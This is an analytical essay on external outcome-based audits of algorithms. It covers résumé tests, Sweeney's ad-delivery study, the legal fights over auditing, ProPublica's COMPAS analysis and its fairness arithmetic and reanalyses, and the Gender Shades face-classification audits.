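# External algorithm audits as evidence for testing AI systems by their outcomes

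## From housing discrimination tests to audits of algorithms, up to 2014

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of how an algorithm behaves. Researchers vary its inputs or collect its outputs to learn how it treats people. Since about 2014, academics and journalists have audited search engines, advertising systems, court risk scores, face analysis software and language models, usually without help from the companies behind them. Their results bear on whether regulators, buyers and the public, when deciding whether to trust a system they cannot inspect themselves, should review how its maker governs it or measure what it does.

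Process review means checking documents, policies, controls and development steps without measuring what the system does. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, produces something close to it on a large scale. Every year, companies such as Meta, TikTok and AliExpress publish reports on the risks their services pose, and auditors they hire publish assessments of the safeguards. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand.

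Outcome testing means measuring what a system returns (its outputs) or what then happens to people (its outcomes). For COMPAS, a risk score that the news organisation ProPublica tested in 2016, the output is the score and the outcome is whether the defendant goes on to commit another crime. If somebody loses a job because an employer saw an advertisement on a screen, the advertisement is the output and the lost job is the outcome, which is far harder to measure.

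Most of the audits that made the field well known are external, meaning that the system's maker neither employed nor commissioned the auditors. This independence usually limits auditors to black-box access, which means they can see the system's inputs and outputs but not its code, data or internal workings.

### Testers and matched résumés

In the 1970s, economists in the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the "audit study" to detect racial discrimination in housing (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, *Auditing Algorithms*, 2014). In the in-person version, hired testers pose as people who want a home, a mortgage or a job, and researchers compare how landlords, banks or employers treat them. This version is imperfect because two testers never differ in race alone, and testers who expect discrimination may unintentionally provoke it.

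Correspondence tests use written applications instead of human testers. In the best-known example, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés that were virtually identical except for the name. Some names were common among black babies and rare among white babies in Massachusetts birth records, and others were the reverse. The study circulated in 2003 and was published in 2004. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) summarises the result as 50% more callbacks for white-identifying names.

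The researchers could attribute the gap in callbacks to the names because they assigned names to résumés at random. If they had compared callbacks for real black and white applicants, differences in schooling, experience or the employers they chose could have produced the gap. Random assignment spreads such differences evenly over both groups, apart from chance imbalances that shrink as the number of résumés grows, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the name. Employers may still have reacted to something other than race that they read into a name, such as class, because random assignment isolates only the effect of what the researchers varied. Researchers can measure this effect without reading an employer's hiring policy or proving what the employer intended.

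Hiring audits with invented applicants deceive employers, who have not consented to the experiment, and waste the time of honest ones. Sandvig and colleagues note that researchers accept this because, under US research ethics, harm is weighed against the value of the knowledge. They also describe a study in which the harm outweighed the value. In 2001 a business school professor at Columbia University sent restaurants invented complaints of food poisoning to study customer service, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

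### Arrest advertisements, 2012 to 2013

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, used the names from the résumé study to examine online advertising. She had noticed that a search for her own name brought up an ad suggesting she had an arrest record. Google's advertising system delivered the ad for Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records.

Sweeney compiled 63 first names that earlier research had linked to black or white babies, then searched the web for real people with those names, which gave her 2,184 full names. She checked the racial associations against photographs where she could find them, and 88% of the pictures for black-identifying names showed black people, while 96% of those for white-identifying names showed white people. In September and October 2012 she searched each full name once on Google.com and once on Reuters.com, which carried Google's ads, clearing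 the browser's history before each search. She then counted how many of Instant Checkmate's ads suggested an arrest.

| Site | Names | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com | Black-identifying | 488 | 291 (60%) |
| Reuters.com | White-identifying | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| Google.com | Black-identifying | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| Google.com | White-identifying | 66 | 53 (80%) |

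Sweeney calculated that chance would produce a gap like the one on Reuters.com less than once in a thousand times. She also applied a rule of thumb from US employment law, under which a practice becomes suspect when one group's rate of favourable results falls below 80% of another's. On Reuters.com, 40% of the ads for black-identifying names were neutral, against 52% for white-identifying names. The ratio is 77%, which is below the threshold, though the rule was written for employment and not for ads. The gap can't be seen in the overall average, 53% of ads suggesting an arrest, but only in disaggregated results, which are reported separately for each group.

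The evidence for a difference in outputs is good, but less clear-cut than the significance test suggests. The test treats each ad as a separate observation, but the ads were grouped under about sixty first names, and the share of arrest ads varied widely from name to name. Arrest ads appeared 81% of the time for "Dustin", a white-identifying name, and 25% of the time for "Imani", a black-identifying one.

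The evidence on causes is much weaker. Sweeney could choose which names to search, but she could not randomly assign first names to surnames, as researchers can with fictitious résumés. This matters because Instant Checkmate's founders told her that they had assigned ad texts to groups of surnames, and surnames also differ by race. Google's system for choosing between ad texts may also have contributed. It first gave each version of an ad the same chance of appearing, then shifted towards whichever version drew more clicks. If the public clicked on "arrested?" more often beside black-identifying names, the system would have learned to show it there, even if nobody had told it to take race into account. Sweeney left the question of cause open. She also did not measure whether anyone lost or was denied a job because of the ads.

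### Five ways to audit a platform

In 2014, Christian Sandvig, a communication scholar at the University of Michigan, and three colleagues at the University of Illinois made a general proposal based on such tests. They began with the example of SABRE, a computer system owned by American Airlines that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. The airline's staff discovered that agents tended to pick the first flight listed even when it was not the best one, and they chose ranking rules that favoured American's own flights. They called this work "screen science". Agents and competitors noticed long, expensive American flights at the top of the list. When Congress asked about the bias, the airline's president, Robert Crandall, defended it as the reason for building the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to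 anyone who asked.

Sandvig and colleagues wanted a remedy for platforms such as Google, YouTube and Facebook, and they doubted that disclosure would work again. They borrowed the audit study instead, but changed its purpose. Housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, whereas an algorithm audit usually targets one company, because a few companies dominate each market. This makes it more like investigative reporting or a prosecution. It also needs many tests, since a single odd result on a personalised site could have many causes. Sandvig and colleagues described five audit designs, and they used the word "audit" more loosely than Metaxa, Park and colleagues later did in *Auditing Algorithms* (2021).

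In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it. Companies guard their code as a trade secret, and publishing it would help spammers. Reddit, which published most of its code at the time, withheld the part that protected its voting system. The law professor Frank Pasquale had suggested that trusted experts could hold such code in escrow. Sandvig and colleagues thought that even then, reading the code would reveal little. No programmer writes a line that tells the machine to discriminate by race. A formula with many variables gives no prediction until someone puts values into it, so the harm may lie in the combination of an algorithm and its data. They cited Reddit's ranking code, which expert programmers could all read but publicly disagreed about. The programmers made progress by feeding data into it and watching the results.

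Sweeney's ads show how strong this argument is, because a rule to show the ad text that gets more clicks looks harmless in the code and discriminates only if users click in a discriminatory pattern. But code can still be useful evidence, even if it is insufficient. SABRE's bias was in its ranking criteria, where a competent reader could find it, and access to Instant Checkmate's ad texts and Google's click records would have settled the question of cause that Sweeney had to leave open. The argument concerns disclosure of code and doesn't cover process review, but it can be extended: if the full code does not determine how a system treats people, a policy document about the code determines it even less. A reviewer can answer this further claim by pointing out that a good process may require the maker to run tests with realistic data and act on the results.

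A noninvasive user audit doesn't interfere with the platform. It asks users what they saw, or asks them to share their searches and results. This breaks no rules, but it involves no random assignment, so if poorer users report worse results, there could be many causes. People also misremember, and on some survey questions self-reports are wrong as often as half the time. Software that records the screen reduces that error, but users will still withhold information about health, money or race, the subjects where discrimination matters most.

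In a scraping audit, a program sends a platform repeated queries and stores the answers. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this approach to count the 76,897 micro-genres into which Netflix sorted its films. Scraping suits information that is already public, but it also has trouble establishing cause, because the script does not pose as different kinds of user.

A sock puppet audit solves that problem. A sock puppet is a fake user account that a researcher's program runs to see how a platform treats a given kind of user. The researcher can create accounts that differ in only one trait and assign that trait at random, as with the résumés. Fake accounts can also represent people who would be hard to recruit or question, such as users with HIV. The drawbacks are that the researcher lies to the platform and that enough fake accounts might disturb the algorithm under study.

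The crowdsourced audit replaces the program with people, whom researchers hire through a service such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk or recruit as volunteers. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising design. It can use many testers and need not involve deception, since researchers could pay people in many countries to run the same search and save what they see. Their decisive reason was that, in their reading, US law probably forbade a program to act as a user but allowed a person to act like a program, a distinction they found absurd. The sock puppet audit arguably gives better evidence, because hired people differ in their accounts and browsing histories, much as the testers of the 1970s differed in their manners.

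### What the law allowed, and what it allows now

The main obstacle was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law that makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". If a website's terms of service define authorization, a researcher who breaks them by scraping or opening a fake account may be committing a crime. One of the four authors had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. Some scholarly associations also held that researchers must obey terms of service, which could make the results impossible to publish. Sandvig and colleagues observed that a kind of test landlords had to accept in the 1970s had become legally dangerous to run on websites.

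They proposed "regulation toward auditability", in which the state would make it possible for outsiders to test companies' algorithms rather than order companies to publish them. They asked for exceptions to the Act for audits in the public interest, ethics guidelines for weighing a company's terms against the value of the research, and funding for a standing "algorithm observatory". The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, later went further and urged that regulators be able to penalise platforms that obstruct independent audits.

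In June 2016 Sandvig, his co-author Karrie Karahalios, the computer scientists Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, and a journalism non-profit sued the US government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. By 2018 only Wilson and Mislove's free-speech claim survived. They planned to post fictitious jobs and job seekers on hiring sites such as LinkedIn and Monster and see whether race, gender or age changed a candidate's rank. On 27 March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. The judge reasoned that such terms are long, opaque and changeable, and that enforcing them with criminal penalties would let every website define its own crimes.

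The ruling gave researchers only limited protection. Companies may still be able to sue them for breach of contract, and the judge decided the case by interpreting the Act, so he did not rule on whether the Constitution protects audits. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) pointed out that the decision does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia. Still, sock puppet audits have proved more workable than the researchers who proposed them expected. *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (Asplund, Eslami and colleagues, 2020), which Sandvig and Karahalios co-wrote, reported two audits with fake profiles in the year of the ruling.

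The European Union instead uses the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms and search engines, those that reach about a tenth of the EU's population each month, to assess their own risks, undergo audits and give researchers data (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The same law therefore contains both process review and a way for outsiders to check it. Researchers can ask a platform directly for public data under Article 40(12), or ask a national regulator, in most cases the Irish one, to order the release of non-public data under Article 40(4).

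The European Commission found X, formerly Twitter, in breach of Article 40(12), which covers researchers' access to public data. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X fine reveals about data access under Article 40*, €40 million of X's fine was for that breach. The Commission also made clear that researchers need not pay, belong to an institution or live in the EU to get access. In July 2026, it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

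Researchers have been able to request non-public data from platforms since October 2025. By May 2026 they had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained access, according to Brandstätter (2026) in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. No request had been approved by September either, according to Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a report on a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. The conditions are demanding because applicants must work at an academic institution, study a "systemic risk" to the EU, show that they cannot get the data elsewhere, meet security standards and apply separately for each platform.

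In August 2026 the Commission extended the law's reach by adding ChatGPT to the list as a search engine. But Article 40 gives researchers access to data without permitting them to open fake accounts. Researchers who want random assignment still have to create it from outside the platform, with scripts or hired testers, and take the platform's terms of service into account.

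## ProPublica's test of the COMPAS risk score, 2016

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched the risk scores of real defendants in Broward County, Florida, with records of whether the police later arrested them again. It relied on records because researchers can't invent criminal defendants and vary one trait at a time, as they can with job applicants or user accounts.

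### What COMPAS is, and who had already tested it

Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998. Courts, prisons and probation offices across the United States use it to estimate whether a person will commit another crime. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) likens the method to the way insurers price the risk of a car accident. The software compares a person's record and questionnaire answers with those of a reference group of offenders, and returns a rank from 1 to 10. A score of 4 means that 60% of the reference group looks riskier. Scores up to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

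The Broward sheriff's office began using COMPAS in 2008. Its staff interviewed people in jail for about twenty minutes and passed the scores to the judge who decided on pretrial release. A combined score of 8 or more led to a recommendation for electronic monitoring.

Earlier studies had also compared COMPAS scores with later arrests. *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of the Compas Risk and Needs Assessment System* (Brennan, Dieterich and Ehret, 2009), Northpointe's own study, covered 2,328 people entering probation. According to ProPublica, it reported a concordance of 69% for white people and 67% for Black people. Concordance is measured on pairs of one person who re-offends and one who does not. It is the share of pairs in which the person who re-offends had the higher score, so tossing a coin would give 50%. *The LSI-R and the Compas* (Fass, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2008) covered 975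 men released from New Jersey prisons and reported that the score's validity was inconsistent across racial and ethnic groups.

The most relevant test took place in Broward, where the sheriff's office commissioned criminologists at Florida State University to check the tool. Their study, *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010), was also external. It followed 5,575 people released from the county's jail, 2,518 of them for a full year, and reported results by race.

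| Risk level | White people arrested again within 12 months | Black people arrested again within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 18.8% | 18.2% |
| Medium | 38.7% | 38.9% |
| High | 58.5% | 62.7% |

They found no significant racial differences in these rates, although the separate score for violent crime worked less well for white people. They concluded that COMPAS was "highly predictive of future recidivism".

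The table shows how many people at each score level the police arrested again, as percentages by race. It doesn't show how many of the people who were not arrested again had a high score, and readers can't work this out without the number of people behind each percentage.

Few people had asked the second question about any American risk tool. ProPublica cites a 2013 review of 19 tools by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh, who found that in most cases only one or two US studies had examined a tool's validity, and that the tool's developers had often done those studies themselves. Desmarais told ProPublica that she could find no substantial set of studies on racial bias. In a small precedent from 2006, Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army counted wrong classifications by race for a rival tool, and ProPublica copied his method. COMPAS had already been tested on outcomes before ProPublica's analysis,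 and some of those tests reported results by race, but they did not include this count. A reviewer of Northpointe's procedures would have found the gap only by knowing to ask for it.

### Scores matched to two years of arrests

Florida's open-records law let ProPublica get the scores without the company's cooperation. ProPublica asked the sheriff's office for every score from 2013 and 2014, received data on 18,610 people, and kept the 11,757 whom staff had assessed before trial. It downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. The journalists checked 400 random cases and found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They also collected jail and prison records so that they would not count time in custody as time without a new offense.

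ProPublica defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. To count errors, the journalists dropped people with less than two years of follow-up, leaving 7,214 people. They treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide said that supervising agencies take more interest in these scores than in low ones.

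ProPublica's study most resembles a scraping audit, one of the five designs that Sandvig and colleagues described in 2014, but it doesn't quite fit because the journalists scraped court records and did not query COMPAS. Since they did not vary any inputs, they could not show that a defendant's race caused a high score, but they could compare the scores with what later happened to the defendants.

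| | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The false positive rate, the share of people without a new arrest whom the score had marked as higher risk, was 44.8% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the score had marked as low risk, was higher for white defendants, at 47.7% compared with 28.0% for Black defendants. These figures count both medium and high scores as higher risk. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false positive rate was still higher for Black defendants, at 16% compared with 5% for white defendants.

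The journalists also fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex with the same prior offences and later arrests.

Concordance, the measure Northpointe had used, was almost the same for white defendants (62.5%) and Black defendants (62.3%). Both figures are below the 70% that Northpointe had called satisfactory in its study. COMPAS did better among 91,334 parolees in California, for whom *An Analysis of Prisoner Reentry and Parole Risk Using COMPAS* reported an equivalent measure of 0.70.

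A less famous result is that high scores overstated the risk for women. Among people with high scores, 61.2% of men but only 47.5% of women re-offended within two years. Blomberg and colleagues had published a similar gap in 2010 (62.1% against 51.3% after one year), in an outcome test that Broward County paid for, and noted that the county's version made no adjustment for sex. Northpointe offered a version for women, but ProPublica found that Broward still wasn't using it, so the county apparently left the tool unchanged after the 2010 test.

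### Northpointe's reply and the arithmetic behind it

Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias. According to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the journalists had chosen statistics that ignored the two groups' different base rates, meaning the share of each group to whom the predicted event happened (51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones). Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also disputed the finding in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*.

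The company preferred the positive predictive value, the share of people marked as higher risk who go on to re-offend. The table above gives 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854). A judge can therefore read the label "higher risk" in nearly the same way for both groups. The gap is wider for the label "low risk", since 35% of the Black defendants who received it had a new arrest, compared with 29% of the white defendants.

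Both sides were using the same eight counts, and a short derivation shows how their measures depend on each other. Write p for the base rate, FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. In a group of N people, pN re-offend, and the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not re-offend gives the false positive rate:

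FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For Black defendants, the counts give a false positive rate of 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720, or 44.8%. For white defendants, they give 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523, or 23.5%. Both match the published rates.

If Black defendants had the white base rate (966 of 2,454) but kept their own positive predictive value and false negative rate, their false positive rate would fall to 27.5% (0.649 × 0.588 × 0.720). That would remove about 17 of the 21 percentage points between the groups. If white defendants instead had the Black base rate, their false positive rate would be 38.3%, which accounts for 15 of the 21 points. In both calculations, the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap once the other two quantities are fixed.

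This supports Northpointe on the arithmetic, but it doesn't settle whether the score is fair, because that depends on which quantities one chooses to hold fixed. If COMPAS had made errors among Black defendants at the same rates as among white defendants, 70% of the Black defendants marked as higher risk would have had a new arrest, compared with 59% of the white defendants marked that way. The label would then indicate a lower chance of a new arrest for white defendants, who could complain that it exaggerated their risk.

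*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, used ProPublica's data to make a general point: if two groups have different base rates and an imperfect test has the same positive predictive value for both, the groups must differ in their false positive rates, their false negative rates, or both. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan (co-author of the résumé experiment) and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 for scores with many levels. Such a score can meet three conditions at once only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect: a given score means the same probability of re-offending in each group, people who re-offend have the same average score in each group, and people who do not re-offend also have the same average score in each group.

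So a vendor can nearly always find one measure on which an imperfect tool treats two groups differently and another on which it treats them alike. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and points out that the harm depends on how people use the score. If a judge detains everyone marked as higher risk, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, the judge jails Black defendants at nearly twice the rate of white ones, even if the positive predictive values match. If a probation office uses the same score to offer drug treatment, a false positive does the person much less harm.

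### Arrests are not crimes

Northpointe's defence depends on base rates measured by arrests. Barenstein (2019) notes in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that some people commit crimes without getting caught and that the amount and aggressiveness of policing may affect the figures. If the police arrest Black residents more readily than white residents for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing rather than conduct. Some predictions about Black defendants would then count as correct because of how the police behave, and some white defendants counted as false positives would have re-offended unnoticed. Court records cannot show how large this effect is. ProPublica's findings have the same weakness, because the journalists used the same arrests to decide which scores were wrong.

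The score can also influence the outcome it is supposed to predict. Barenstein cites work by Bo Cowgill, who found that judges sometimes follow COMPAS when they set bail and that longer detention before trial affects whether people re-offend.

### Two reanalyses

ProPublica published its data and calculations, and other researchers used the data to test so many definitions of fairness that it became perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field. It took three years for anyone to report a basic error in the data. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. Barenstein found that the journalists had removed these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. This left 998 too many re-offenders in the data and inflated the overall recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

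| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

The correction does not change the false positive rates, because they involve only people without a new arrest, whom the journalists had handled correctly. The false negative rates barely change, because the extra re-offenders had much the same scores as the others. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds. The correction does more to weaken the figures that Northpointe relied on. In the corrected data, about half of the white defendants marked as higher risk had no new arrest, and the difference in positive predictive value between the groups grows from four points to six. The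 worked example changes little, from 27.5% to 25.9%.

Both Northpointe and Flores et al. reanalysed the data to rebut the story and missed the error. An unconnected economist could find it because the data were public. Nobody outside Northpointe can do the same check on the data the company used to build COMPAS.

The regression has held up less well. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula. Northpointe's documentation describes a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales on subjects such as criminal history and employment. Race is not included. If that description is right, each extra year of age should lower the raw score by the same amount. They looked at the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history, so little besides age should affect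 them. These scores fell more slowly at older ages, by 0.056 a year up to the age of about 33, by 0.032 up to 50 and by 0.021 after that.

After subtracting this curve, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. ProPublica's published regression sorts defendants into three age bands, so Rudin and colleagues are not quite fair when they argue that ProPublica went wrong by assuming a straight-line effect of age. But the bands are crude. If Black defendants were younger than white ones within a band, part of the effect of age could appear as an effect of race. This criticism does not affect the error counts, which do not depend on the regression. Rudin and colleagues did find, however, that a model using only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition, as one would expect from the arithmetic of base rates.

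Their attempt to reconstruct the formula also shows the limits of black-box access. COMPAS collects 137 variables, but the public data lacked all 12 items behind the employment and education subscale and all 10 on substance abuse. One question, about how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, could bring in race indirectly, but outsiders couldn't measure its influence without the answers. Some defendants with long criminal records had low scores, and the researchers couldn't tell whether somebody had mistyped an entry or the formula was working as intended. They also concede that they cannot verify their reconstruction. Outsiders could establish how the errors fell on each group, but they would have needed the formula and the answers to explain why, or to show that a particular person's score was wrong.

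### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, had already argued in court that he could not challenge his COMPAS score because its formula was a trade secret. A judge had referred to the score when sentencing him to six years in prison. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State v. Loomis* in July 2016, two months after ProPublica's story. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

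The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and it required reports that contain the score to carry written warnings. These include warnings that the formula is secret, that studies have raised the question of whether such scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk, and that nobody had completed a validation on Wisconsin's own population. The court drew on ProPublica's analysis for the second warning. It did not require a Wisconsin validation as a condition of further use. A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score is in doubt, but not how large its errors are or in which direction to correct for them.

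The Florida university centre that had validated COMPAS in 2010 later tested a different pretrial tool for neighbouring Palm Beach County. *Validation of the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument–Revised in Palm Beach County* (Copp, Blomberg and colleagues, 2019) lists an "assessment of predictive bias" in its subtitle, alongside the usual estimate of overall validity.

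## Gender Shades and its follow-up audit, 2017 to 2019

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reports tests, run in April and May 2017, of three products that label a photographed face "male" or "female". The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that sold its product as Face++. Such software is easier to test than COMPAS because testers can know the right answer before they start, whereas ProPublica had to wait two years for new arrests to judge whether a COMPAS score was wrong.

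Joy Buolamwini was a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. As a student there, she had found that face-tracking software did not reliably detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask, as she told the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019). Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, so the audit was external for IBM and Face++ but not strictly external for Microsoft. The two researchers had only black-box access, so they sent photographs to each service, as a software developer would, and recorded the labels it returned.

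### What a buyer could learn in 2017

The three companies sold gender classification as part of a set of face analysis tools that other firms could build into their products. Neither a customer nor a reviewer could learn from the documentation how well it worked. Microsoft warned that its results "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any guarantee of accuracy. None of the three companies published results on an existing test set for gender classification or disclosed which photographs it had used for training.

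The standard test sets would have been little help because most of the people in them were lighter-skinned. IJB-A, a set of 500 public figures that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2015, was meant to be geographically diverse. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled each person's skin type and found that 79.6% were lighter-skinned. In Adience, another common test set, 86.2% were lighter-skinned.

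NIST had also tested nine gender classifiers and found that they were 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points less accurate on women's faces than on men's. It used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of the ten places it covered was in Africa or the Caribbean. The official test therefore provided little evidence about how the gap between men and women varied with skin colour.

### Portraits from six parliaments

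Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose African and Nordic countries to get a wide range of skin types, and parliaments with many women to get similar numbers of women and men. The portraits were public, and most showed a cooperative person facing the camera, which should make the faces easy to classify.

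Buolamwini and Gebru sorted people by skin type because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many shades of skin. A surgical dermatologist gave each face its final label on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker, so that a label one step off would rarely matter. They took each person's gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the products did.

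They then reported disaggregated results for four groups. The error rate here is the share of a group that the software misclassified.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone in the benchmark | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
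| Everyone, if the groups had the same shares as in IJB-A | 2.2% | 3.3% | 5.1% |

The last row is a calculation from the other figures. IJB-A consists of 4.4% darker-skinned women, 16.0% darker-skinned men, 20.2% lighter-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men. If Microsoft's product made errors in each group at the rates in the table, its overall error on such a test set would be:

0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0.0% = 2.2%

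The company could then have advertised an accuracy of almost 98% for software that got one darker-skinned woman in five wrong.

The paper gives its error rate as "1 − PPV", where PPV is the positive predictive value, but the labels for PPV and the true positive rate, the share of women whom the software labels female, appear to be swapped. The benchmark has about 566 women and 704 men. If Microsoft's product labelled 89.3% of the women correctly and 2.6% of the men wrongly, about 505 of the 524 faces it labelled female belonged to women, a positive predictive value of 96.5%. The paper prints that figure as the true positive rate. The mix-up doesn't affect the comparison between groups.

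### Were the photographs to blame?

Nearly all the darker-skinned people in the benchmark sat in African parliaments, and most of the lighter-skinned people sat in European ones, whose portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform. The differences in the software's results might therefore have come from the photography. To test this, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were similar in quality to the European ones. There were 437 of them, showing 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned people.

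Among the South African subjects, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of these women and IBM 33.1%, but neither misclassified more than 5.7% of any other group. The sample included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so Microsoft's true error rate for them could be as high as about 10%, which is still less than half its rate for darker-skinned women.

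So differences between the parliaments' photographs cannot be the main explanation. Cameras could still have lost detail in dark faces, since their default settings tend to favour lighter skin. Microsoft's perfect result for darker-skinned South African men does not rule this out, because a classifier that tends to label unclear faces male would classify the men correctly but misclassify women. Buolamwini and Gebru also thought darker skin might go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, but they couldn't check this without seeing that data.

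### The retest of August 2018

On 19 December 2017, the auditors sent the three companies a version of the paper that did not name any of them. They named the companies publicly in February 2018. Computer security researchers similarly tell a maker about a flaw before publishing it, so that the maker has time to fix it.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the benchmark in August 2018. It added Amazon, which was selling its Rekognition software to police forces, and Kairos, a small company whose founder had responded publicly to the first audit. The table shows the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

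| | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.50 |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions. Most of the improvement was for darker-skinned women, whose error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, but every product still had its highest error rate for this group. Amazon misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.50%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

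In the retest, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell to about 1.5% on the same portraits, so the cameras must have captured enough detail. However, the retest left out faces the software failed to detect, so a product that missed difficult faces would have looked more accurate than it was.

IBM had published its own retest on a replica of the benchmark, reporting an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. The outside auditors found 16.97%. IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted every answer. Both are outcome tests of the same product, but a buyer who saw only IBM's figure would have expected about a fifth of the errors the auditors found.

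### Did naming the companies cause the improvement?

The best evidence that Gender Shades prompted the improvements is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions. IBM's version came out after 66 days, Microsoft's after 189 and Face++'s after 190. In August 2018, the two companies that the first audit had not named had error rates much like those of the named companies in 2017, so the improvement was not industry-wide.

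Nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's systems in 2017. Either might have been worse then and improved just as fast, so the two companies are a weak control group. Given what IBM and Microsoft said, the audit probably did prompt their updates, but the retest cannot show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Lam and colleagues later interpreted the retest as an audit of the companies' engineers, since it recorded how people responded to a test result.

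The companies could also have tuned their software to the benchmark. This is less likely because the auditors had not given it to any company before the retest. That doesn't rule it out, because the portraits were on public websites and, according to Buolamwini, researchers at IBM and Microsoft rebuilt comparable data from the description in the paper.

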